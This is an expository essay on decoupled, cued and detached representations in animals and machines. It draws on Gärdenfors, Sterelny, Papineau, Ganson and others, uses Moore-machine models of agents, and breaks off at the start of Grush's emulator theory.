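# Representations decoupled from stimulus and response: what architecture a system needs to have them

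## Reacting to what is present and representing what is absent

A decoupled representation is an internal state of an animal or machine that stands for something in the world and does not depend on one particular stimulus or lead to one particular response. In a reactive system, by contrast, current sensory input determines what the system does at each moment. A moth that turns toward a lamp may need only the light now reaching its eyes. Someone writing a shopping list in the kitchen is thinking about a shop she cannot see and a meal that does not exist yet.

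Philosophers, animal psychologists, neuroscientists and engineers have asked what a system must have inside it to represent what is absent. The usual candidates are a lasting internal state, a model of how the world changes, the ability to plan, and a model of itself. A further dispute is whether anyone can specify the required architecture without implicitly assuming phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be in a given state.

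### The snake, the cat and the chimpanzee

Gärdenfors (1995), in *Cued and Detached Representations in Animal Cognition*, first illustrates the contrast with a snake hunting a mouse, an example he borrows from the ethologist Sverre Sjölander. The snake strikes by sight or with its heat sensors. The bitten mouse usually runs some way before it dies, and the snake then searches for it by smell alone. Even if the mouse drops dead in front of the snake's eyes, the snake follows the scent trail to reach it. To swallow the mouse, the snake must find its head, which it does by touch, although sight or smell could do the job. Each sensory system takes over when the previous one finishes, with no other communication between them. Gärdenfors concludes that the snake has no central representation of a mouse.

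When a mouse runs behind a curtain, a cat expects it to appear at the other side, and it will wait outside a mouse-hole with no mouse in view. Psychologists call this object permanence. The cat is adding information to what it senses, and according to Gärdenfors, this addition makes something a representation. It also makes mistakes possible, because the added information can be wrong.

Even so, the cat is representing a mouse that it recently saw go in or heard scratching. Gärdenfors calls this a cued representation, because something in the present or recent situation triggers it. A detached representation is of something that is not present and that no recent situation triggered. His example is a chimpanzee that walks away from a termite hill, breaks off a twig, strips the leaves to make a stick, and goes back to fish for termites. He finds this impossible to explain unless the chimpanzee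 has a detached representation of a stick and its use.

The chimpanzee is a less clear example of detached representation than it seems. It has just been at the termite hill, so a sceptic can say that seeing the hill triggered its representation of the stick, much as a crunching sound in a closet triggers a cat's representation of a mouse, which Gärdenfors counts as cued. The best reply is probably that the hill contains no stick and that the tool does not exist until the chimpanzee makes it. Gärdenfors grants that there is no sharp line between cued and detached representations, and that detachment comes in degrees and in several types. Defining those types requires a more exact description of an agent than "it has a central representation".

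### An agent as two functions

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, describe an agent as a Moore machine, a device from the theory of computation. It consists of a set X of internal states and two functions:

- a readout function r: X → A, which gives the action for each internal state;
- an update function u: X × S → X, which gives the new internal state for each combination of old state and sensory input.

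At each step the agent performs the action r(x), receives an input s, and moves to the state u(x, s). The action changes the environment's own state, which produces the next input, so agent and environment form a loop. This description does not presuppose a mind, and Virgo and colleagues apply it to a doorstop, which has only one state, as well as to a detective. It also covers artificial neural networks, as several works have noted. *Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* (2020), for example, points out that a recurrent network, which combines each new input with its own previous activity, has the same structure as a Moore machine.

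A reactive system is the special case in which the update function ignores the old state, so that u(x, s) = f(s) for every x. The next action is then r(f(s)), and the same input always produces the same action. In *Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies*, Sakcak, Weinstein and colleagues (2025) express the same idea by letting a robot's internal state be its latest observation. A reactive agent can also choose actions at random. In *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents* (2015), the latest observation fixes only the probability of each action, and the agent still counts as reactive because it has no memory. Sakcak and colleagues note that a memoryless rule is enough for a task when the sensors supply, at every moment, the information needed to choose an action.

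By this standard Gärdenfors's snake is probably not reactive. It strikes when it sees a mouse, but after the strike it follows a scent and no longer responds to the sight of a mouse. The snake must therefore have some internal state that tracks which stage of the hunt it has reached. So if Gärdenfors is right, an animal can have a lasting internal state that affects its behaviour and still have no representation of its prey.

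The delayed response task, a standard one in animal psychology, shows what a system can do with memory alone. An experimenter lights a lamp on the left or the right, switches it off, holds the animal back for some seconds, and then releases it to look for food on the side where the lamp was lit. A reactive system fails because its input at release is the same in both cases. A machine with a small memory succeeds. Its update function puts it in the state LEFT or RIGHT when a lamp comes on and keeps it there in the dark. The release signal then moves it into a state whose action is to go left or go right. The lamp is off by then, but it caused the LEFT or RIGHT state, which simply persisted until release, so Gärdenfors classes delayed responses as cued.

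Some memories depend only on a fixed number of recent stimuli. Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains*, give the example of a moving-average filter, whose state is the mean of the last n sensor readings. Raising n from 5 to 5,000 lets older stimuli affect behaviour, but the last n readings still determine everything the agent does.

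The lamp machine has no such horizon, so the state LEFT persists even if the animal waits a day. By then the lamp hardly belongs to a "recent" situation, and Gärdenfors's definition, read literally, would call the state detached simply because time has passed. His other example of detachment, a memory that the animal can evoke independently of the context in which it formed, suggests testing how the state becomes active instead. Only the left lamp can activate LEFT, whereas a chimpanzee that wants termites can presumably arrive at the idea of a stick from the want, with no stick present. In machine terms, a detached state must be reachable from other internal states under inputs that carry no information about what it represents.

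"Uncued" cannot mean "uncaused", because the starting state and the whole sequence of inputs determine the present state of any deterministic machine. The same would be true of a chimpanzee modelled as such a machine. Internal transitions are also not enough to make a representation. A musical box runs through its states with no sensory input, and those states need not stand for anything.

### Four meanings of "decoupled"

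In a Moore machine, each complete state yields exactly one action, so a representation that can guide several actions must be only part of the state. One component might register where the mouse is and another how hungry the cat is, with the readout function depending on both. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) build the same idea into their definition for neural networks in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They look for something that a simple function can extract from the network's activity. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose control network contains the robot's position on a floor plan.

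With components in view, it becomes possible to separate four properties that go by the name of decoupling.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny uses the term "robust tracking" for registering one feature of the world through several cues. A cat has a component that enters the same state whether the cat hears a mouse squeak, smells it or glimpses its tail. In the snake, each cue drives its own piece of behaviour, and no common component responds to them all.

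Response breadth, also Sterelny's term, is the range of different actions that one internal state can guide. The same information about the mouse can lead a hungry cat to wait or to go round to a second exit, or have no effect on a cat that has just eaten. The outcome depends on the other components of the cat's overall state.

Detachment is the property that Gärdenfors had in mind: the component becomes active although nothing present or recent has triggered it.

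Finally, a system may be able to have a representation without acting on it. A monkey choosing between two branches has to represent both leaps but can make only one. The fullest form of this ability is offline use, in which an internal process runs while the system ignores its sensory input and blocks its motor output. Dreaming may be an example. Gärdenfors supposes that a dog can dream about hunting, which it would do while lying down with its eyes shut.

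Honeybees may have representations that combine some robust tracking and response breadth without being detached. A forager that returns from a patch of flowers performs a dance in the hive that indicates where the patch is. A bee can learn the location by flying there or by following another bee's dance, and can then use it to fly out or to dance in turn. If a single internal state underlies these abilities, which the behaviour alone does not prove, then the bee has some robust tracking and some response breadth, and the state concerns flowers that are out of sight. Yet Gärdenfors denies that the dance involves a detached representation, citing Ernst von Glasersfeld's remark that nobody had observed bees communicating about a food source without actually coming from it or going to it. The journey cues the dance, and the dance gives no reason to think that a bee can consider a location without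 acting on it. Von Glasersfeld was writing in 1976, so the denial depends on what observers had seen by then. The distinction itself does not depend on the facts about bees. In *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, the philosopher Todd Ganson notes that a representation can be independent of any specific stimulus without being detached in Gärdenfors's sense.

### Representation, models and planning

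A representation stands in for something and can be accurate or inaccurate. It must also do more than pass a cause along, which is all a gun's firing pin does between trigger and bullet. Ganson argues that even a reflex can meet this standard. Some molluscs snap shut when a shadow falls on them, because in their habitat sudden darkness makes a predator more likely. In water without predators, the same signal still closes the shell, but every closure is a false alarm. The causal chain from shadow to shell is unchanged, so the response now fails because the signal no longer carries information about predators. Many philosophers disagree and reserve the word "representation" for states that do not depend on a specific stimulus. If Ganson is right, representation and decoupling are distinct, and the mollusc has only representation.

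A world model is internal information about which state follows which action, in a form the system can use for prediction. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the technical literature, adopts a similar definition. Li and colleagues use the term in a weaker sense, requiring only that a network represent the current state of the world, not the effects of actions. The vacuum cleaner's floor plan would meet their definition, but predicting where a left turn would lead takes further information. A world model also differs from the update function u, which every Moore machine has, including the doorstop. The update function determines the agent's own next state when an input arrives, whereas a world model carries information about what would happen outside the agent if it did something it has not done.

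Planning is choosing actions by working out the consequences of alternatives before acting. The psychologist Kenneth Craik wrote in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head has the advantage of being able to try things out there first. Gärdenfors adopts a stricter test from his colleague Agneta Gulz: an animal plans if it represents a starting situation and a goal and can generate a partially ordered set of actions that leads from the first to the second. In his view, a squirrel storing nuts does not pass, because it goes on gathering after its stores are full until the urge is gone, which suggests that no representation of the coming winter guides it. He also held that only humans plan for needs they do not yet feel, but he was writing before most of the experiments on foresight in apes and birds.

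In model-free choice, an agent stores a value for each action in each situation, based on past rewards, and picks the action with the highest value. In model-based choice, it computes the values when it needs them by running a world model forward. The two can look identical until something changes. If a commuter hears that a bridge has closed, she can work out a new route before leaving home if her choice is model-based. A purely model-free commuter has to drive to the bridge, perhaps several times, before the route's stored value falls. Roboticists sometimes use these terms differently. For Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues, a robot's internal states are model-based if they may be constructed using knowledge of the environment and the sensors, and model-free if they may be constructed only from the record of actions and observations. A system without an explicit world model can still contain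 representations. Li and colleagues mention reports of navigation agents, built by model-free methods, that developed what look like internal maps.

A self-model is a representation of the system's own body, actions or internal states. Some self-models demand more than others. An emulator, which takes copies of motor commands and predicts the sensory result, may model only the mechanics of an arm. Gärdenfors takes mirror self-recognition in chimpanzees to show that they represent their own bodies, but not that they represent their own minds. He thinks the ability to represent one's own representations evolved later and grew out of representing the minds of others, especially those one is trying to deceive.

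Gärdenfors calls an animal self-conscious if it can form representations of its own representations. This definition does not require the animal to have conscious experience. He also says that he does not assume animals with simpler representational abilities are aware of their representations or of the processes that use them.

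## Philosophical accounts of decoupled representation

Much of the philosophical literature on decoupled representation starts from Kim Sterelny's *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003). Sterelny wanted to know how natural selection could have produced states that work roughly as human beliefs do. He adopted the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that the function of cognition is to help an agent deal with a complex environment. His account begins with the simplest control system he can describe and adds improvements where they would give an animal a net benefit.

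### From single cues to decoupled states

A detection system links one environmental cue to one adaptive response. Spurrett (2015), in *The Natural History of Desire*, gives Sterelny's example of the cockroach, which runs away when hair cells on its head detect a gust of air like that made by a striking toad. Detection systems take few resources to build and run, but another animal that can produce the cue can exploit them. Some fireflies find mates by approaching the flash pattern of their own species, and predators lure them by flashing the same pattern. Certain parasitic beetles get food from ants by mimicking the ants' chemical signals and gestures. Spurrett is not sure that any real animal fits the definition exactly, since even Sterelny's examples are often more flexible than it allows, but he considers the concept a useful idealisation.

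Corpse removal in ants is close to a fully coupled response. When ants detect the oleic acid of a decaying body, they carry the body out of the nest. Artiga (2016), in *Liberal Representationalism*, describes an experiment in which researchers put extracts of dead ants on live pupae, and workers carried 90% of the pupae to the refuse pile. Living ants give off some of the same chemicals as dead ones but mask them with others, so the cue may be the absence of a sign of life. In either case, the ant responds to a local chemical condition with a single behavior.

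The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls such states "pushmi-pullyu" representations because they describe and command at once. The ant's state would be something like "corpse here" and "take it out" together. The ant has no separate state registering the corpse that it could use for anything else. Humans separate description from command. A person who knows there is milk in the fridge won't get up for it unless she wants milk, and wanting milk is not much help without some idea of where it is.

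Whether an animal needs more than a detection system depends on its surroundings. Sterelny calls an environment transparent when the cues an animal can detect reliably indicate good occasions for particular responses it can make. In a translucent environment, the things that matter to the animal correspond to those cues only in complex, one-to-many ways. Spurrett also calls failures of transparency "opacity". An environment is hostile if other organisms make it less transparent because they benefit from doing so, as camouflaged predators do. Sterelny predicts that selection will favour more discriminating control where it brings a net benefit and a means of achieving it is available, but he does not claim that hostility always leads to cleverer animals.

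Robust tracking is one such improvement. Reed-warblers risk raising a cuckoo's chick, and cuckoo eggs are hard to tell from their own. They decide whether to reject an egg using its size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has recently been near the nest. Because they use several cues, they may still reject a cuckoo egg that matches their own in colour.

Response breadth is an improvement on the output side. An animal that has registered a predator may flee at once, approach it, or carry on with heightened vigilance, perhaps depending on its own condition. It is less obvious why hidden or hostile conditions should favour this step, since they make it hard to know what is there, while response breadth concerns what to do about it. The reason is probably that transparency is defined in terms of responses as well as cues. If the right reaction to a predator depends on its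 distance and the animal's hunger, no single response is always right, even when the sign of the predator is perfectly reliable.

Sterelny calls a state a decoupled representation if it tracks something in the world but does not have the function of controlling any particular behaviour. An animal that combines robust tracking with response breadth has such states. Sterelny considers them "belief-like", at least in humans.

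A system can have one of the two ingredients without the other. *Decoupled Representation* (2005), a post on a philosophy blog, notes that Sterelny allowed that a single cue could in principle feed a decoupled representation. He thought evolution was unlikely to produce this combination, because information that guides many actions has to be reliable. The post also questions his remark that decoupled representation "is nothing but very broad-banded response". An animal might choose among many responses using immediate cues, each specific to its function, without any general-purpose state. Another might consult a long-term memory to make a simple yes-or-no choice.

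### Whether response breadth is enough

A vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle may hide, get ready to fight or merely become more alert. This is Sterelny's first example of response breadth, but Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, points out another reading, which Sterelny acknowledged in a footnote. The monkey may have several finer states, such as "eagle nearby" and "eagle far away", each with its own fixed response. Sterelny replies that the representation of a martial eagle as such is still not tied to any one response. Papineau finds this fair enough, but it makes decoupling depend on how finely one describes the animal. The same problem arises for any Moore machine, because its complete state always fixes the action. An observer can therefore find response breadth by grouping states together and lose it by splitting them.

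Papineau therefore defines a representation as decoupled when the response it produces varies with the animal's motivational state, meaning a state whose function is to bring about a particular result, such as food or warmth. An animal that sees a fruit tree rests in its shade when hot and climbs it when hungry, so the representation of the tree has no effect of its own. This definition requires an independent way to tell motives from beliefs, since otherwise a sceptic could again speak of finer states such as "tree-while-hungry". Its practical advantage is that an experimenter can keep the stimulus constant, change the motive, and see whether the behaviour changes.

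Frogs seem to lack decoupled representations, because they use different visual information to strike at prey, steer around obstacles and jump away from looming threats. Damage to the visual system can impair one of these abilities and spare another. Even an animal that uses a tree for both shade and fruit may lack a decoupled representation of the tree, if it finds the shade by following a patch of shadow and the fruit by sight of the fruit itself.

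Only some kinds of learning help to decouple a representation from a specific response. In stimulus-response conditioning, an animal learns to associate a stimulus with an action without registering what the action is good for. If it has been rewarded with food for pressing a lever at the sound of a bell, it will press whenever it hears the bell, hungry or not. In response-outcome conditioning, it also registers that pressing brings food, and it presses only when it wants food. Such an animal could learn to press the lever at the sound of the bell when hungry and to pull a chain at the same sound when thirsty. Its representation of the bell would be decoupled in Papineau's sense.

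Sterelny conjectured that genuinely decoupled representations may not have appeared until great apes began to keep track of one another's mental states. Papineau expects them to be much more widespread, and thinks Sterelny has little basis for denying them to rats. The psychologist Tony Dickinson had explained some of his experimental results by crediting rats with sophisticated reasoning, while Sterelny preferred to explain them by learned responses that are sensitive to the rats' drives. Papineau agrees with Sterelny about the experiments, but argues that such responses are what Sterelny's own definition of decoupled representation requires.

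Christensen (2010), in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, argues that decoupled representation, properly understood, is ubiquitous among multicellular animals. He also argues that it fails to capture belief-like representation. A definition that nearly every animal meets is too weak to pick out belief, unless animals such as jellyfish have beliefs too. Papineau notes that even an animal capable only of stimulus-response learning can learn to respond differently to near and distant fruit trees, which might explain why the definition is so easy to meet.

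Walmsley (2022) defends Sterelny in a thesis on the dispute. He reads Christensen as arguing that Sterelny's most complex control system evolved as early as the nervous system. He also answers Akins and Pollon, who argue that detection systems, the lowest level of Sterelny's ladder, cannot explain a great deal of even the most basic behaviour. He thinks neither objection calls for major revision. But he grants that Sterelny gives few details of how simple control develops into complex control, and that behaviour often involves continuous coordination in which input and output are harder to separate than Sterelny suggests. The last concession is significant because robust tracking is defined on the input side and response breadth on the output side.

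Another experiment by Dickinson shows that decoupling is a property of particular pieces of information, not of an animal as a whole. Rats that get food by pressing a lever stop pressing if food arrives just as often without it. But they still press if a brief flash precedes each extra delivery, apparently because they attribute the extra food to the flash. Rats are therefore sensitive to what causes what. Sterelny denied that this causal knowledge is decoupled, because the experiments show rats using it only to press levers.

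Papineau agrees, and offers an architectural explanation. A rat's representation of a bell is a temporary change in a perceptual system, and various processes can use it. The rat's knowledge that pressing a lever brings food probably consists in its disposition to press when hungry. If so, this knowledge can guide only pressing. If the rat is described as a Moore machine, its two functions are fixed, so learning must alter some component of its state, but only the part of the readout that produces lever-pressing uses that component. Papineau suspects that most animals store most of their causal knowledge this way. He would look for the origin of higher cognition in the shift to explicit representations of causes, which an animal can combine in open-ended inference. He leaves open whether this shift happened in many species or only among recent human ancestors.

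### Drives and desires

Sterelny did not think his account of beliefs carried over to desires. In his view, an animal's internal environment is mostly transparent, because all its parts benefit from its reproduction and selection should make the signals between them clear rather than deceptive. A thirsty animal needs only the sensation of thirst, and it is hard to see what it would gain from representing drinks as a goal. A built-in ranking can settle conflicts between drives, and here Sterelny cites with approval the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose robots work without central representations. Sterelny reserves the word "preference" for motivation based on representations of the external world, which lets an animal reason about means and ends. He attributes preferences to hominids and perhaps a few other species.

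Spurrett replies that honest signals can still be unclear. Artificial sweeteners set off receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugars. Information about body temperature comes from separate receptors for cold and warmth, which are unevenly distributed. Cold receptors outnumber warm ones by about eight to one on the human nose and four to one on the cheeks, while the lips have almost no cold receptors. The brain has to combine these signals before it can use them, just as the reed-warbler has to combine several facts about an egg. So robust tracking is useful inside the body too.

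Even an animal that perfectly detected its own needs would still have to choose how to meet them. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer. Most food also supplies water, and places to eat differ in the energy they require, the competition there and the risk of predators. A fixed ranking of drives will often work well enough, but it is as rigid and open to exploitation as a detection system. Spurrett thinks that animals facing these choices need a general sensitivity to reward, which lets them rank actions by the rewards those actions have brought in the past.

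Papineau, too, finds the line between drives and preferences less clear than Sterelny does. Sterelny treats the ability to acquire new wants as one mark of preference, but many birds and mammals have this ability. For example, an animal that habitually passes a landmark on the way to food comes to value passing the landmark for its own sake. Papineau concludes that humans can want more things than other animals because they can represent more things, not because they have a special kind of motivation.

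If this is right, decoupling in Papineau's sense requires no desires more sophisticated than hunger and thirst. Planning does not require a new kind of motivation either. Spurrett describes means-end reasoning as mainly a representational achievement, in which an animal simulates how one state of the world would lead to another and evaluates the results with the same sensitivity to reward that it uses in ordinary experience. On this account, an ordinary reward-seeking animal would need to add a world model in order to plan.

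### Representing what is absent

Sterelny's and Papineau's definitions do not require the represented thing to be absent. In their examples, the eagle is overhead and the tree is in view. Absence is central to Gärdenfors's distinction between cued and detached representations, so the two approaches can classify the same state differently. Sterelny considered whether animals' spatial knowledge might be decoupled and found no clear evidence that this knowledge guides a wide range of actions. Gärdenfors needs only evidence that an animal can represent a place while it is somewhere else. He proposes removing an obstacle and seeing whether the animal takes the shortcut this opens.

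Brinck and Gärdenfors (1999) revised the definition in *Representation and Self-Awareness in Intentional Agents* so that a representation of something present can still be detached, provided it could have been active without the thing being there. This is possible because the animal generates the information itself and needs no sensory input to evoke it. The revision is an improvement, since otherwise a chimpanzee's representation of a stick would stop being detached as soon as the chimpanzee picked one up.

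Brinck and Gärdenfors also divide detached representations into two classes. Some depend on a real referent, such as a rat's map of a maze, because the rat must have encountered the maze. Others are independent of any referent, such as human fantasies about things that do not exist. They put a chimpanzee's representation of a stick for termite fishing in the second class, because no stick in its surroundings triggered the representation. But they also explain the distinction by whether the animal could have the representation without ever having encountered the thing represented. A chimpanzee that has fished for termites before has encountered many sticks, so the example fits their first explanation better than their second.

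Brinck and Gärdenfors call all of an animal's detached representations together its inner world, which is their version of Craik's small-scale model. An animal with only cued representations has to rely on trial and error. They hold that an inner world must be unified to belong to one agent, and that this unity comes from the brain and the organs of perception and action working together. They reject the idea of a central unit that surveys the inner world.

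An inner world cannot guide action on its own. To keep her dental appointment, Liz Taylor must know that Liz Taylor is due at the dentist's at noon on the 1st of April, and also that she is Liz Taylor and that today is the 1st of April. Brinck and Gärdenfors call representations of this second kind indexical, because their content depends on who has them, where and when. A rat planning a route also needs an indexical representation, since it has to represent its own present location on the map. This is a very modest kind of self-model, which does not require the rat to imagine being somewhere else or to wish that it were. A planner therefore needs some states that remain tied to what it now perceives, as well as detached representations.

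Detachment also comes in degrees. To think that a dog is hungry, a creature must combine a concept of the dog with a concept of hunger, and it should be able to use each concept in other combinations. In a 2009 paper, the philosopher Elisabeth Camp distinguished creatures that can recombine their concepts spontaneously from those that do so only when a suitable stimulus prompts them. She thinks humans belong to the first group and most other animals to the second.

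Danón (2022), in *Conceptual recombination and stimulus-independence in non-human animals*, divides each of Camp's categories in two. For example, a deer with the narrowest ability can think that a wolf is here only when it perceives signs of a wolf here and now. A deer with a somewhat broader ability can think that a wolf was here earlier, but only when something like a fresh track prompts the thought. A deer capable of what Danón calls lean spontaneous recombination can think of the wolf by the river when nothing around it points to wolves or rivers, if it has met a wolf there before or has an innate representation of the situation. With robust spontaneous recombination, it needs neither, and can think of a wolf in a place where it has never known one to be.

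These abilities correspond fairly well to the earlier distinctions. The cat at the mouse-hole has recently heard scratching, so it needs only the broader kind of prompted recombination. The rat's map is something like the lean spontaneous kind, and human fantasy is the robust kind.

Representations that arise from hunger or other internal prompts are harder to classify, and neither Camp nor Danón fully settles whether they are detached. Camp's prompted thinkers can also think about what would immediately satisfy a present need, so a hungry chimpanzee's thought of termites might count as prompted. But the chimpanzee has to reason about means to get from the thought of termites to the thought of a stick, and Camp gives animals that can do this an intermediate position. Danón deliberately leaves internal stimuli out of her classification.

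### Whether a reflex involves representation

Sterelny and some other philosophers think that a state tied to one stimulus and one response is not a representation. Ganson calls them chauvinists and their opponents liberals. The two sides disagree about cases such as the pupil reflex, in which receptors in the eye respond to the intensity of light and the pupil narrows or widens accordingly. In a simple version of the reflex, one cue leads to one kind of response. Nothing in it is decoupled, so chauvinists conclude that nothing in it represents the light.

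Fred Dretske gave one of the main arguments for this conclusion, although he did not start from decoupling. He held that a state represents something if it came to control behaviour because of the information it carries. A state carries information about a thing if it changes the probability of that thing. The designer of a thermostat chooses a metal strip because its shape carries information about the room's temperature. Learning can also give a state control over an animal's behaviour because of the information it carries. After some bad encounters with wasps, a bird comes to avoid insects with their colouring. If the colouring stopped predicting stings, the avoidance would normally fade for lack of reinforcement, so the bird's behaviour depends on the information.

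Poisonous dart frogs can kill a predator before it learns to avoid them, so natural selection has to wire in the aversion to their colours. If some of these predators ended up in a region where every brightly coloured frog was a harmless mimic, the colours would no longer carry information about poison, but the predators would still avoid the frogs. Dretske inferred that the information does nothing to explain the avoidance. He would say the same about the pupil reflex, because it is also wired in.

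William Ramsey thought even Dretske's condition was too weak. Someone may plant a tree because it makes shade on the porch more probable on sunny afternoons, but the tree does not inform anyone of anything. He also likened receptors to a gun's firing pin. Morgan (2013) explains in *Representations gone mental* that Ramsey wanted anyone who posits a representation to say what job it does as a representation. A full account of how kidneys filter blood, for example, would not show that they use representations to do it. Ramsey thought internal models meet this demand because they share the abstract structure of what they stand for and the system manipulates them to reason about it.

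Ganson replies to both by generalising his mollusc case into a test, in which one changes the information a signal carries without changing its causal role and sees whether the behaviour still succeeds. With the dart frogs, one would vary the ratio of poisonous frogs to mimics. The more mimics there are, the more often a predator passes up an edible frog. Flower growers run a version of this test when they use artificial light to make plants bloom out of season. The plants' receptors still trigger flowering, but the light no longer indicates the time of year.

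Ganson openly replaces Dretske's question of why the animal behaves as it does with the question of why the behaviour succeeds or fails. Both can be right about the dart frogs, since the wiring explains why the predator turns away and the information explains how often turning away is the right response.

The pupil reflex is a harder case for Ganson than the frogs. The reflex has to match the pupil's size to the intensity of light at the eye, and that same light triggers it. It is hard to see how anyone could change what the receptor signals indicate about the light without also interfering with how light causes them. Ganson accepts that the reflex does not use light as evidence of anything further. He still counts the signals as representations, because they pass from a sender to a receiver much as an alarm call does, and because doing so lets one explanation cover all adaptive reflexes.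 This appeal to a unified theory is weaker support than the evidence his test provides in the other cases.

Artiga reaches the same conclusion from teleosemantics, a general theory of representation. In the version he uses, a state is a representation if it stands between a sender, whose biological function is to produce the state when a certain condition holds, and a receiver, whose function is to produce a certain effect in response. Male sticklebacks attack fish with red bellies, and the brain state that links seeing red to attacking counts as a representation. The signals between the eye's receptors and the muscles of the iris presumably count too.

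A common objection is that causes and biological functions fully explain such mechanisms, so calling anything in them a representation adds nothing. Artiga replies that this works only if explanations by function and explanations by representation are independent. If, as teleosemantics holds, being a representation just is having the right functions in a sender-receiver system, the two do not compete. The objection therefore assumes that teleosemantics is false, which is what it was supposed to help show.

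Artiga also sees no reason to demand decoupling, though Sterelny had offered one in earlier work. Piping plovers perform a distracting display when a predator approaches their nest, and they respond to the intruder's distance and line of approach. In different light or from a different angle, the same danger would have produced different stimuli but the same display, so a good explanation of the display has to mention the danger. A good explanation of why an ant removes a corpse mentions the chemical that triggers the removal, because the ant would react to nothing else. Sterelny concluded that plovers have representations and ants do not. Artiga accepts that the two animals differ but doubts that the difference has anything to do with whether their states are representations.

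Schulte (2019), in *Challenging Liberal Representationalism*, objects that Artiga has answered the wrong argument. Schulte distinguishes the claim that one explanation excludes the other from what he considers the real explanatory challenge to the liberal view, and argues that Artiga's defence does not meet that challenge. Two properties can be identical without both descriptions being useful, so it seems fair to ask liberals what we learn about a bacterium or a pupil by calling its internal states representations. Ganson's point about success and failure is one answer, though it works better for dart frogs than for pupils.

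This dispute has limited bearing on the architectural question. Liberals agree that the pupil reflex is not decoupled, and deny only that representation requires decoupling. Because they find representations in both the reflex and a plan, their notion of representation does not help to distinguish a planner from a reflex. Morgan makes a similar point against Ramsey, arguing that Ramsey's internal models, once properly defined, are no different from receptors and that even plants have them. In his view, they seem special only because people confuse them with the mental models that humans apparently use offline, in remembering and imagining. Explaining those mental models, he argues, requires a richer notion of representation. Andy Clark and Rick Grush looked for a minimal version of such a notion in emulators that can run without the body.

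### Plans and anti-representationalism

Some philosophers want to explain even plans without representations. Schlosser, in *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency*, distinguishes a modest position, that much of human behaviour needs no representations, from a radical one, that we should try to explain all human behaviour without them. Both start from skilled activity such as driving or jazz improvisation. Mentally representing every small movement would seem to demand a lot of the brain, and the situation appears to guide a skilled person directly. Representationalists reply that practice builds up unconscious representations of goals in the motor system, which then run with little effort.

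Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio replied in 1994 that the examples most often used to support the radical position are not "representation-hungry". A driver can rely on the road because it is there. Representation-hungry tasks concern things that are absent, non-existent or merely possible, or things that share only an abstract property. The environment then contains no suitable stimulus to guide the agent, so it seems that something inside the agent must stand in for what is missing. The pupil reflex is not representation-hungry, because the light it depends on is always present.

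Jan Degenaar and Erik Myin deny that dealing with absent things requires representations. They suggest that when people imagine something absent, they re-enact and rearrange past experiences. If perception involves no representations, as they believe, re-enacting it may not involve any either. This argument depends heavily on their account of perception, and it does not explain how a re-enacted experience can guide someone toward something absent.

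Schlosser grants them the point for the sake of argument and turns to planning over time. He argues that planning is more than a combination of thinking about the absent and thinking about the abstract, and that it is very hard to explain without representations even if those two are not. For example, a woman decides on Monday to take a train on Friday morning. On Tuesday she buys a ticket, on Wednesday she turns down a dinner invitation for Friday, and on Thursday night she sets an alarm. Nothing in her surroundings calls for these actions by itself, and they fit together only because of a journey that has not happened yet. The ticket or a note in her diary, which an anti-representationalist could point to, helps only because she can connect it with the journey.

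Her plan passes every test that defenders of representation have proposed. The same state guides several different actions, as Sterelny requires, and it can do so with no train in sight. It also suits Ganson's method better than the pupil reflex does. If the railway company changes the timetable without her knowledge, she will act as she would have anyway and miss her train, and her outdated information about the departure explains why. A modest anti-representationalist can accept all this and still deny that the pupil reflex or skilled driving involves representations. Schlosser considers that position unstable. One difficulty is that plans have to take effect through skilled movements, so anyone who accepts that the plan is a representation has to explain how it guides those movements.

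The radical position is harder to refute with examples, because its defenders can raise the standard for what counts as a representation. According to *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, a critical blog post, Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin refuse to call anything a representation unless it has the reference, truth and inferential connections of language. The post objects that this makes the dispute merely verbal. Whatever Hutto and Myin call it, the woman still needs some lasting internal state that concerns Friday's train and can guide her on Tuesday, on Wednesday and on Thursday night.

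## Designs that let a system represent without sensing or acting

A lasting internal state can keep a traveller to her plan of taking Friday's train, but it does not explain how she made the plan. She made it at home on Monday by working out what would follow from taking one train or another. Psychologists, philosophers and engineers have proposed designs for a system that can do this, and most of them develop Craik's idea of a small-scale model in the head.

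### A place to try things out

Craik used "model" to mean something that works in the same way as the thing it models. One of his examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys that looks nothing like the sea but goes through a matching sequence of changes. In the 1943 passage that Gärdenfors quotes, the organism's model covers its "own possible actions" as well as external reality. Without the actions, the model would be much less useful. A sailor can use a tide predictor to learn when the water will be high, but not what will happen if he leaves an hour early, because the machine has no input for his decisions.

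In 1978 the philosopher Daniel Dennett described an "inner environment" that can interact with whatever might come to control behaviour. In the 1990s he ranked creatures by how they arrive at the right action. A Darwinian creature has fixed behaviour, and natural selection eliminates those whose behaviour is unsuitable. A Skinnerian creature tries actions and repeats the ones that bring rewards, which works only if its first mistake is not fatal. A Popperian creature tests possible actions internally and performs only those that pass. Dennett named it after Karl Popper, who said that such testing lets our hypotheses die in our stead. A Gregorian creature, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also thinks with tools that others have made, such as words.

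Testing actions in an inner environment helps only if that environment resembles the outer one. Gärdenfors gives the example of a monkey that imagines a branch where there is none and soon dies. He expects natural selection to produce a good enough match. But bodies and surroundings also change within a lifetime, so a Popperian creature needs both a model and a way to keep it accurate.

### The emulator

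In the design of the philosopher Rick Grush, the senses keep the model accurate. Grush (2004), in *The emulation theory of representation*, begins with the control of movement. A controller in the brain receives a goal, such as having the hand on a cup, and produces motor commands. In feed-forward control, it works out the whole series of commands before the arm moves. In feedback control, it keeps comparing the arm's position with the goal and issues whatever command will reduce the difference. An emulator adds a third possibility, which is to control the arm using predicted feedback. It works in four steps:

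1. The controller sends a command to the muscles and a copy of the command, called an efference copy, to the emulator.
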